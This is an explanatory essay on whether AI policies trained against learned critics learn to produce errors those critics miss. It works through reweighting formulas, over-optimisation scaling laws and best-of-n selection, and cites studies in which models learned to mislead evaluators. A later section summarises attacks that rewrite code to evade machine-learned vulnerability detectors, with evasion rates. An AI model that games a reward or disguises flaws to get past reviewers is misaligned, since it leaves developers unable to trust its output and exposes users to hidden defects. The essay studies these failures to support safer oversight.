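# Will AI models trained against learned critics write flaws the critics miss?

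## Policies, critics and the flaws critics miss

Language models now write code, proofs and technical answers faster than people can check them, so developers use other models to look for errors. In reinforcement learning, the model that produces the work is called the *policy*. The *critic* is a learned model that scores, accepts or criticises that work. Developers can use a critic to filter finished work, and they can also train the policy on the critic's verdicts. This training should improve the policy wherever the critic is right. But because the policy earns reward whenever the critic finds no fault, it may end up making mostly errors that the critic cannot find.

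Take a patch, meaning a proposed change to a program. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an AI agent called Copilot can write a patch and open a pull request, which asks the project to merge it. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), an AI reviewer of the same name can now give these pull requests a full review. Days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that the reviewer's approval can count toward the approvals a project requires before a merge. The option is off by default. Where an administrator turns it on, one model's verdict on another model's patch helps decide what enters the code. The arrangement is already common: in a survey that Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. (A vendor of AI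 code review paid for the survey.)

The same kind of verdict can also set a reward. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a critic that reads the full record of an agent's attempt at a software issue and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate that the attempt succeeded. They added this number to the policy's reward. An attempt that passed the issue's tests earned 1 plus the critic's score, a failed one earned the score alone, and an unfinished one earned the score minus 0.5. A passing attempt therefore always earns at least as much as a failing one. But among passing attempts, including wrong ones that the tests miss, only the critic's score determines which earns more. The policy trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, compared with 51.8% for a policy trained on tests alone.

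### How a policy trains on a score

In each round of training, the policy receives a task and produces several outputs, and the critic scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring outputs less likely, and the next round starts from the adjusted policy. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each output with the others for the same task. In the notation of *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), output *i* with score *r*ᵢ gets the "advantage"

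*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / (std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G) + ε)

where *G* is the number of outputs, std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes an output more likely, a negative one less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight patches for one bug. The critic accepts three (score 1) and rejects five (score 0), and one of the three accepted patches is wrong. The mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so every accepted patch gets an advantage of about +1.29 and every rejected patch about −0.77. The wrong patch gets the same advantage as the two correct ones because the calculation uses the critic's scores and not the *ground truth*, which is whether each patch is correct.

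*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) expresses this as a sum. Training raises the probability of acceptance, *p* = *p*_G + *p*_H, where *p*_G is the probability of a correct output and *p*_H the probability of a wrong output that passes. The increase can come from either term. The paper also proves that the complete record of a training run, including every output, score and gradient, looks statistically the same whether all the accepted outputs are correct or some are wrong, so no monitor that reads only this record can tell the two cases apart. The proof assumes a checker that never changes and accepts every correct output, but the practical lesson does not depend on those assumptions. Somebody has to establish ground truth without the critic, by expert reading or stronger tests, before anyone can say whether training increased correct outputs, accepted errors or both.

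Many developers add a *KL penalty*, a term that keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour. Some update the critic as the policy changes, while others keep it fixed (a *frozen critic*). A critic can also shape the output without training the policy. Shum and colleagues had a model attempt each issue 32 times and kept the attempt their critic scored highest, which raised the share of solved issues from 51.6% to 62.0%. Revision has a similar effect when an agent keeps changing a patch until the reviewer stops objecting. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports a pull request that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight. *Optimisation pressure* is the general term for repeated selection or training that favours outputs the critic scores highly.

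Training a policy on a critic tests the critic more harshly than using it to pick the best of several attempts. Shum and colleagues compared two critics that were almost equally good at picking, with gains of 4.7% and 4.5%. A policy trained on one improved steadily, but training on the other became unstable and collapsed. That critic often gave high scores to failed attempts, a weakness that had barely shown when it was used only to pick the best attempt.

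### What a critic can be

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of outputs, train a *reward model* to predict those judgments as a number, and then train the policy on the predictions. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a variant in which a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges the output on each one, and the combined judgments become the reward.

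A *verifier* judges whether an output is correct. Engineers also use the word for ordinary programs, such as a script that compares an answer with an answer key, but only a learned verifier counts as a critic here. Ordinary programs tend to err by rejecting correct answers, and learned verifiers by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. For code, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) also distinguishes checks that run the patch from checks that only read it. Reading takes fewer resources and needs no working installation of the software, but it can be less reliable and sometimes responds to style more than function. One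 verifier that only reads patches, from *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025), judged 72.2% of them correctly and still served as a usable reward.

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using rewards from a *vulnerability detector*, which looks for security holes. The policy received 2 points if the detector judged its code secure and none otherwise. Averaged over four benchmarks, the detector found 81% of the vulnerable samples, and 59% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. Wu and colleagues foresaw that the policy could earn the points with an empty program, which contains no vulnerabilities, so they added separate rewards for keeping the code close to its original length and structure.

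Finally, a critic can write a *review* that describes in prose the problems it finds, as Copilot's reviewer does and as OpenAI's CriticGPT did in 2024. A developer must reduce the review to a score or a verdict before training on it.

### Recall, false positives and missed flaws

The measures of a critic are easiest to understand from real counts. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, 90 patches written by AI agents and asked for a verdict on each. All 90 had passed the benchmark's own tests, but stronger tests and a later recheck of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. With the model's effort setting on high, the verdicts were as follows.

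| | Critic rejects | Critic accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Correct patches | 2 | 33 | 35 |

*Recall* is the share of real flaws that the critic catches, here 30 of 55, or 55%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound outputs that the critic wrongly flags, 2 of 35, or 6%. The 25 wrong patches that got through are *missed flaws*: real errors in outputs that the critic accepts. (Papers on training often call these "false positives", because they count acceptance as the positive result. Here a false positive is always a sound output that the critic flags.)

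The figure of 25 may be too high. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check something that the original issue did not require, so the reviewer may have been right to accept some of them. Shen and Zhang also work for a company whose product uses this kind of review to decide which code to accept, though a recall of 55% is not a favorable result for the product. The sample also contains a much higher share of wrong patches than normal work would. If one patch in six were wrong, about the rate Shen and colleagues found for this project, 91% of the patches the reviewer accepted would be correct, compared with 83% without a reviewer.

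Nobody had trained the agents against this reviewer, so the table shows how it performs before any optimisation pressure. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the reviews, all 20 verdicts stayed the same. This is a small sample, but it suggests that misses depend mostly on the patch and the reviewer rather than on chance. A policy can learn to repeat a flaw that the reviewer consistently misses, which would not be possible if the misses were random.

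Critics with higher recall usually also produce more false positives. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), an automated search produced a series of AI code reviewers. The early ones accepted 85% of failing patches and 89% of passing ones. The last accepted only 19% of failing patches, a recall of 81%, but it also rejected more than half of the passing ones. The right balance depends on how the critic is used. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI gave up some recall in its deployed code reviewer to spare developers false alarms, while its training-time checks accept more false alarms in exchange for higher recall.

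A critic's recall also depends on which model wrote the flaws. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models and 17% of those from strong ones. None of those models had been trained against the verifier. So when a critic's recall drops over a training run, the policy may have adapted to the critic, or it may have become more capable and stopped making obvious mistakes.

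### Three possible answers

The question "Will the policy write flaws the critic misses?" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The mildest possibility is *residue*, meaning that the errors left after training are mostly ones the critic misses. If training on the reviewer in the table goes well, the policy's next 90 patches might include 78 correct ones, 2 flawed ones that the reviewer catches and 10 that it misses. Missed flaws would then make up 83% of all errors, up from 45% before training, even though their number would have fallen from 25 to 10. We would expect residue from any useful filter, and it is compatible with a large improvement. It is a problem for anyone who keeps using the same critic to look for the remaining errors, because the critic would catch only 2 of the 12.

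*Growth* is worse, because missed flaws become more common than they were before training. Suppose the 90 new patches include 50 correct ones, 5 with flaws the reviewer catches and 35 with flaws it misses. The policy has improved, from 35 correct patches to 50, and the share of accepted patches that are wrong has slipped from 43% to 41%. But 35 wrong patches now get through, up from 25, because the reviewer accepts more patches overall. Moya and colleagues make the same distinction in their mathematics, so their remedy targets the frequency of accepted errors rather than their share of accepted outputs. Growth can also occur while the policy gets worse, as in their language model experiment, where the reward rose while correctness fell.

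The third possibility is *concealment*, in which the policy shapes its flaws so that they are hard to find. Residue and growth can both occur while the policy makes the same kinds of flaws as at the start, in new proportions. In concealment the flaws themselves change, so an error that would once have been obvious now takes a form, or comes with an explanation, that gets it past the check.

The clearest early evidence for concealment comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used people in place of a learned critic. Wen and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and gave human evaluators three minutes to judge each answer. They compared only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the result can't be due to training fixing the easy cases. The evaluators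 accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it, while the model's accuracy barely changed. On programming tasks, acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points, and the trained model's code was harder to read. The models were small by present standards and the judges were hurried people, so only the direction of the change is useful evidence about current critics.

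None of the three requires intent. Wen and colleagues used ordinary rewards and never asked the model to mislead anyone. The update rule makes whatever scored well more likely, so if confident arguments for wrong answers score well, the policy will produce more of them. It need not represent the critic or the fact that the answer is wrong.

### What security research can contribute

Few experiments have trained a policy against a learned critic and then used independent ground truth to measure which flaws remained. Security researchers have studied a closely related problem for more than a decade. Their critics are learned detectors that flag malicious files or vulnerable code. Attackers alter a flagged sample until the detector no longer catches it.

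These studies have a methodological advantage over most training experiments because the ground truth is fixed from the start. The attacker makes *semantics-preserving changes*, edits that leave what the program does unchanged, so a malicious file stays malicious and a vulnerable function stays vulnerable. A detector that caught a sample before the edits and passes it afterwards has therefore failed. The usual measure is the *evasion rate*, the share of flawed or malicious samples caught before an attack that pass after it.

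The analogy is limited because an attacker has to keep the flaw and can only get past the detector by disguising it. A policy whose patch the critic rejects can also raise its score by fixing the bug. Evasion rates therefore measure how easily flaws can be hidden from a critic. How often training leads a policy to hide them depends on whether a repair or a disguise is easier for it to find.

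## How selection by an imperfect critic favours the errors it misses

When training includes a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the training objective has an exact formula. With this formula, one can calculate how common missed flaws should become from how often the starting policy produces them and how the critic scores them.

### The reweighting formula

Let *π*₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting policy produces output *y*, and *r*(*y*) the critic's score for that output. Training looks for the policy *π* with the highest value of

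average score of *π* − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies match, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that the old one seldom produced. The number *β* sets the price of moving away. The best policy is

*π*_β(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

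where *Z* is the sum of *π*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave an early statement of this result for language models. They treat the starting policy as a prior belief and the score as evidence. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, includes a short proof that no other policy does as well. The quantity that training maximises equals *β* · (log *Z* − KL(*π* ‖ *π*_β)), and this KL term is zero only when *π* is *π*_β itself.

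Training therefore multiplies the probability of each output by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the output's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Two outputs with the same score keep the same odds relative to each other, even if one is correct and the other is not. A large *β* keeps the policy close to where it started, and lowering *β* increases the effect of any difference in score. If one output scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 7.4 when *β* is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when *β* is 0.1.

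Suppose a policy writes patches for a bug. At the start 60% are correct, 30% have flaws that the critic catches and 10% have flaws that it misses. The critic scores a patch 0 if it catches a flaw and 1 otherwise. With *β* at 0.5, the correct patches get a weight of 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43, the missed flaws 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74 and the caught flaws 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Dividing by the total of 5.47 gives about 81% correct patches, 13.5% missed flaws and 5.5% caught flaws.

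This is an improvement, since errors fall from 40% of patches to 19%. But per 100 patches, the critic caught 30 of the 40 errors before and catches only 5.5 of the 19 after, so its recall drops from 75% to about 29% even though nobody changed it. Missed flaws also rise from 10% of patches to 13.5%. A team that judged progress by the critic's rejections would think it had removed more than four fifths of its errors, when it had removed about half.

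If *β* shrinks towards zero while the scores stay at 0 and 1, the policy approaches the starting policy with every rejected output removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Here that means 85.7% correct patches, 14.3% missed flaws and a recall of zero. Real training may give a different result. Dymetman argues that a network that cannot represent the filtered model exactly tends to concentrate its probability on a few accepted outputs as *β* shrinks. The score would be the same whether those outputs were all correct or all missed flaws.

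### When missed flaws score higher than correct work

The critic could instead give patches with flaws it misses a score of 1.2, while correct patches still get 1, perhaps because the flawed patches have a more confident explanation or a more familiar style.

| Score of missed flaws | *β* | Correct | Missed | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 60% | 10% | 30% | 75% |
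| 1.0 | 0.5 | 81% | 13.5% | 5.5% | 29% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | under 0.01% | near 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 76% | 19% | 5% | 21% |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 45% | 55% | under 0.01% | near 0 |

At *β* = 0.5 the extra 0.2 does little harm. At *β* = 0.1 patches with missed flaws make up most of the output, and the policy is correct less often than before training. As *β* decreases, the share of correct patches peaks at about 76% near *β* = 0.44, then falls while the critic's average score keeps rising.

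The two cases differ in whether missed flaws score higher than correct work. The odds of a missed flaw against a correct patch start at 1 to 6, and training multiplies them by exp((*r*_missed − *r*_correct)/*β*). If the scores are equal, this factor is 1 at any *β*. If missed flaws score 0.2 higher, it is about 1.5 at *β* = 0.5 and 7.4 at *β* = 0.1.

Missed flaws can grow without such a lead, as in the first case. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the exact condition while studying why models learn to agree with users' false beliefs. A behaviour becomes more common when exp(*r*/*β*) is higher, on average, among the starting model's outputs that show it than among those that don't. In the first case the averages are 7.4 for missed flaws and 5.3 for everything else. The second average is lower because it includes caught flaws, and the probability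 they lose goes to both correct patches and missed flaws. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, used the same formula to predict, before training, which failures of a robot policy would become more common while its success rate also rose.

Under weak pressure, the condition reduces to comparing plain average scores, which a developer can measure on the starting policy. Under strong pressure, the highest scores matter most. Shapira and colleagues show that an unwanted behaviour can then spread despite a low average score, if rare examples of it score extremely well.

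### Picking the best of several samples

Best-of-*n* selection, which keeps the highest-scored of *n* attempts, has much the same effect without any training. Shum and colleagues used it with 32 attempts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) showed how close a version of it comes to the formula. This version draws the number of attempts at random from a Poisson distribution, and the analysis assumes evenly spread scores. The KL of the result from the starting policy was within 0.007 of the KL for the ideal reweighted policy with the same average score.

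For a critic that only accepts or rejects, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact success rate. If a sample is both correct and accepted with probability *a*, and accepted at all with probability *s*, then picking at random among the accepted samples succeeds with probability

(*a*/*s*) · (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ)

In the patch example, *a* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.7. Four samples give 85.0%, and more samples can't raise this above *a*/*s*, or 85.7%, the same limit as in training. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already identified this ceiling for programs checked with unit tests. When each wrong program that passed also carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

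When patches with missed flaws score 1.2, best-of-*n* selects such a patch whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. With two samples, the share of correct patches rises from 60% to 72%. With eight, it falls to 43%, and the share with missed flaws reaches 57%, close to the result of training at *β* = 0.1. Khalaf and colleagues compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

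Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It can rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the outset, or fall and then recover. Iyengar proves that as *n* grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct outputs among those with the highest score. On MATH-500, the answers ranked highest by a scorer called Weaver were correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same scorer reached only about 43%, worse than a single call to a judge.

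Tasks that need many attempts are mostly ones that the policy rarely solves, so more of their accepted answers are wrong, even though further sampling on any single task does not change the chance that an accepted answer is right. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer, and had human experts recheck the accepted ones. The experts judged 28% of them wrong where two attempts had been enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. A developer who samples more heavily to find training examples for hard problems will therefore collect a growing proportion of answers with flaws the critic missed.

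### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

The standard measurements of this rise and fall come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which examined how far one can optimise a policy against a learned score before true quality drops. Human labels were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores.

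With *d* as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d* · (*a* − *b* · *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d* · (*a* − *b* · log *d*)

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants *a* and *b* for each method. Roughly, *a* describes the early improvement and *b* how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Under best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and falls back to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

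Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so policies could optimise against them for longer. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

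They also considered what kind of critic error could make quality fall. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for noise, but true quality still rises with the score. Such noise cannot explain why their curves turned downward. They attributed most of the decline to policies moving towards outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the score no longer tracks quality.

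Gao and colleagues thought these GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned against extrapolating to systems that could. The gold score measures overall quality, so it can't be used to separate missed flaws from other kinds of decline.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preference data with no separate reward model. But a simple quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the formula's exact form may not matter much.

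Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and *K* is the KL the policy may use. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, the data cannot support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Logarithms grow slowly, so by this rule 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the rule fitted the peak scores well (*R*² between 0.95 and 0.99). A plain logarithm did nearly as well for the smallest reward models. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-*n* and a computed version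 of the reweighting formula, and have yet to test policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Weights, samples and prompts

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-*n* for the same change in score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, September 2026) compared three ways of optimizing for a critic's score: training the policy's weights, selecting among its samples, and repeatedly editing the prompt that steers it.

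Training can make a very rare behaviour common, and the change is hard to find by inspecting the weights. Selecting the highest-scoring of *n* samples returns only outputs that the starting policy produced, and its KL divergence from that policy is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.2 for eight samples. However, a larger batch is more likely to contain a rare error that the critic overrates. People can read a prompt and undo an edit, but a single added line may change behaviour a great deal, so limiting the length of an edit does not limit the KL divergence. In a production system that Wahi describes, a prompt edit raised the rate at which a judge approved the model's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and its precision at finding defects had not changed.

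Wahi also calculated an example with five possible outputs and a starting quality of 0.31. In one version, the critic overrated two rare, poor outputs. Both best-of-*n* and the reweighting formula, which stood in for training, first raised quality to almost 0.7. Under the strongest pressure, quality then fell to 0.40 with the formula and close to 0.10 with best-of-*n*. A more restricted method, which stood in for prompt edits, could not concentrate entirely on the most overrated output and finished at 0.60. In the other version, the critic overrated a poor output that was already common. Quality then fell from the start under the formula and best-of-*n*, and the restricted method ended at 0.04. The example uses invented numbers and no language model, but it is enough to show that the three methods have no fixed order of safety, because even a small change is dangerous if the critic's worst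 error lies close to where the policy starts.

### What limits the effect

The starting frequency of missed flaws matters because the formula only multiplies existing probabilities. If 0.1% of the patches had missed flaws and scored 1.2, training at *β* = 0.1 would raise their share to about 1.2%, compared with 55% if they started at 10%. At *β* = 0.03, however, even these rare patches would outnumber the correct ones.

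A more capable policy may also start with flaws that are harder to catch. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar measured how often wrong programs passed the original tests. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs from stronger models are still more often correct, because those models write fewer wrong ones. Learned critics showed a similar pattern that was easier to correct. At a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from a larger Llama model more often than from a smaller one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

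The critic's scores set a second limit. If the critic only passes or fails outputs, missed flaws score no higher than correct work that passes, and their share can grow by at most a factor of 1/*s*, where *s* is the share of outputs the critic accepted at the start. This factor is 1.43 for the patches, but it can be much larger on a hard task. For example, if a policy starts with 2% correct answers, 2% missed flaws and 96% caught flaws, strong selection pressure would raise the shares of correct answers and missed flaws to 50% each.

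The last limit is how far the policy may move. An inequality that Wahi uses, applied here to the share of missed flaws, limits the rise in that share to √(KL/2). In the worst case in the table, the KL is about 0.81, so the share could rise by up to 64 percentage points, and it rises by 45. In the mildest case, the KL is 0.19, so the share could rise by up to 31 points, and it rises by 3.5. The bound is loose, and it protects against missed flaws only if the KL is kept under control. Dymetman notes that some recent work on long reasoning tasks drops the KL penalty. A policy that writes the same missed flaw every time earns full reward when scores are pass-or-fail and there is no penalty.

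## Attacks on machine-learned vulnerability detectors

Wu, Du and colleagues rewarded a policy whenever a vulnerability detector classified its code as secure. A reward like this works only if the detector still finds flaws in code that has been changed to pass it. Security researchers have tested whether detectors do by making semantics-preserving changes to code.

### What the detectors read

The smallest detectors are *fine-tuned code models*. A developer takes a language model that has already learned from a large body of code and trains it on thousands of functions to predict whether each is labelled vulnerable or safe. CodeBERT, a typical example from 2020, has 125 million parameters. It labels one function at a time and reads only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked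 5,480 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable version and its repair. In 27% of the pairs, the two versions were identical within the token limit, so a model trained on them gets the same text with opposite labels.

A *graph-based detector* converts code into a graph whose nodes are pieces of the program, such as variables and conditions. The edges show which statement can run after which, and where each value comes from. A neural network then combines information from connected nodes to predict whether the code is vulnerable. The graph is useful because many vulnerabilities depend on a path through the program, for example from a user's input to a memory operation performed without checking the input's length.

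Large language models can also reason about code in words. Some detectors built on them read a single function and write an analysis before giving a verdict. Others divide the work among several model calls or look up similar past vulnerabilities. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can search a whole repository, run parts of it, and report where a flaw is and how an attacker could reach it.

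### What they miss without an attack

Vulnerable functions are rare in real software, which makes detectors hard to train. Li and colleagues tested models on 25,536 recent functions, of which 646 were vulnerable. Five small models trained on data with a similarly low share of vulnerable functions classified almost every function as safe and caught an average of only 3% of the vulnerable ones. Training on equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions raised that average to 58%. But the models then also flagged 21% of the safe functions, so only 6–8% of the functions they flagged were vulnerable.

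The same five models caught 75% of the flaws in test functions from the collection they had trained on. The drop to 58% on new code suggests that some of what they learned was specific to that collection. CodeLlama-13B, which was prompted but not trained for the task, caught every flaw because it flagged every function.

Vulnerabilities are harder to find in whole repositories. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could locate known vulnerabilities in popular open-source projects. In the hardest group, the best agent found 7 of 31, or 23%, even though the agents were given the title and description of the public security advisory. The scoring was strict, though, because an agent had to name both the place where an attacker's input enters the program and the place where it does damage, each to within five lines. In 30% of the failures, the agent had reached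 at least one of the right files but neither of the right places. The agents could read and search the code but not run it, and they used models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, not the strongest ones from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Stronger agents with fewer restrictions can do much better. In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 40 JavaScript applications, averaging about 37,000 lines, each with a known vulnerability. All 40 vulnerabilities became public after the tested models were released, so the models could not have memorised them. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found all 40. OpenAnt, a specialised JavaScript detector, found 87.5%, ZCode with GLM-5.3 found 70%, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.1-sol found 62.5%.

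Perfect recall on one kind of flaw does not guarantee good recall on another. The same model, Opus 5.5, caught only 55% of the wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' experiment. Most of those patches failed to do what they should, and a reviewer can judge that only by working out the intended behaviour. Security flaws, by contrast, often break a more general rule.

### Why an equivalent program can get a different verdict

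A loop that prints the numbers from 0 to 9 can be written as a "for" loop, which sets, tests and increases the counter on one line, or as a "while" loop, which does these on separate lines. Both print the same output, but a fine-tuned code model reads a different sequence of tokens for each, and a graph-based detector may receive a graph with different nodes and edges.

Ordinary training teaches a detector to label its training examples correctly, but it doesn't require the detector to label a function the same way when its "for" loop is rewritten as an equivalent "while" loop. If the vulnerable functions in the training data happened to contain more "while" loops, the detector could learn to treat a "while" loop as evidence of a vulnerability. Line breaks can also affect the result, even though a C compiler ignores almost all of them. When Li and colleagues removed them from the test functions,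 the performance of one model, PDBERT, fell by about 6.9%.

This lets a policy earn reward by concealing flaws instead of fixing them. Suppose it writes a flawed function in two equivalent forms, equally often, and the detector gives one form a score of 0 and the other a passing score of 1. Under the reweighting formula with *β* at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the passing form by 7.4. The detector then catches the flaw 12% of the time, down from 50%, although the function is no safer.

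Li and colleagues measured the average effect of such differences by applying four semantics-preserving changes to loops, conditions and comparisons wherever they fitted in 23,144 functions, producing 48,182 variants. Splitting a compound condition into separate branches had the smallest effect, lowering performance by 1.3% on average. Negating a condition and swapping its two branches lowered performance the most, by 15.8%, perhaps because this moves related lines further apart.

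One model, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average. Li and colleagues credit a task in its original training that teaches it to represent different versions of the same code similarly. A learned detector, even a small one, therefore need not be sensitive to the form of the code.

Another approach is to remove irrelevant code before the detector reads it. *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to write queries that search a graph of the program for potentially dangerous paths. An ordinary program then extracts the code that affects those paths, called a *slice*. The slice is about 68% shorter than the original for single functions and 91% shorter for larger codebases. A second model, fine-tuned from QwQ-32B-Preview, classifies the slice as vulnerable or safe.

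Risse and others found that just renaming functions or parameters made detectors perform much worse. Lekssays and colleagues, responding in part to that work, report that their own system maintained its performance under various changes of syntax. This is plausible, because edits outside the slice never reach the second model. But edits to the dangerous path do reach it, and if the first model's queries miss that path, the second model cannot find the flaw.

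### Searching for a version that passes

An average loss of a few percent can hide a much larger weakness, because an attacker can try many versions and needs only one to pass. Rath, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *NATGVD*, tested this on three graph neural networks and two fine-tuned code models. They generated rewritten versions of the vulnerable functions each detector had caught, and saw only its verdict on each version, without a confidence score. A function counted as evading the detector if any of its versions passed.

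| Detector | Type | Evasion rate, one change in one place | Evasion rate, all versions tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | Graph neural network | 39.3% | 53.0% |
| ReGVD | Graph neural network | 27.7% | 36.0% |
| Devign | Graph neural network | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| UniXcoder | Code model trained with some graph information | 7.3% | 13.5% |
| LineVul | Code model without graph information | 1.8% | 2.1% |

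The changes would not have looked suspicious in a review. Rath and colleagues consulted ten developers and researchers, and all ten said they would not find such code strange in a project.

UniXcoder, which had lost only 0.1% on average in Li and colleagues' test, missed 13.5% of the flaws it had previously caught. The two experiments used different data, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But a gap is expected, because Li and colleagues applied changes indiscriminately and the second experiment selected the ones that worked. Optimisation pressure also selects changes that work, so the 13.5% figure is the better guide for a critic used in training.

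Rath and colleagues conclude that graph-based detectors are more exposed to attack because small edits can change much of the graph. The table supports this only loosely, because the three graph neural networks were trained on one dataset and the two code models on another, so some of the difference may come from the data.

An attacker who can see a detector's confidence score can search more efficiently, because the score shows which failed versions came closest to passing. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used this score to guide a group of candidate rewrites against CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. It reversed 75.3–97.3% of the verdicts across nine combinations of model and dataset. In a test with a limited budget, the search needed only about 70 queries per program.

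These percentages include safe programs that the attack caused a detector to flag, so they are not evasion rates. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on code with confirmed vulnerabilities, and the share of flaws the detectors missed rose in every setting. The result is relevant to the choice of reward because a policy trained on a detector's numerical score gets the same kind of gradual guidance, while one trained only on verdicts gets no signal until one of its outputs passes.

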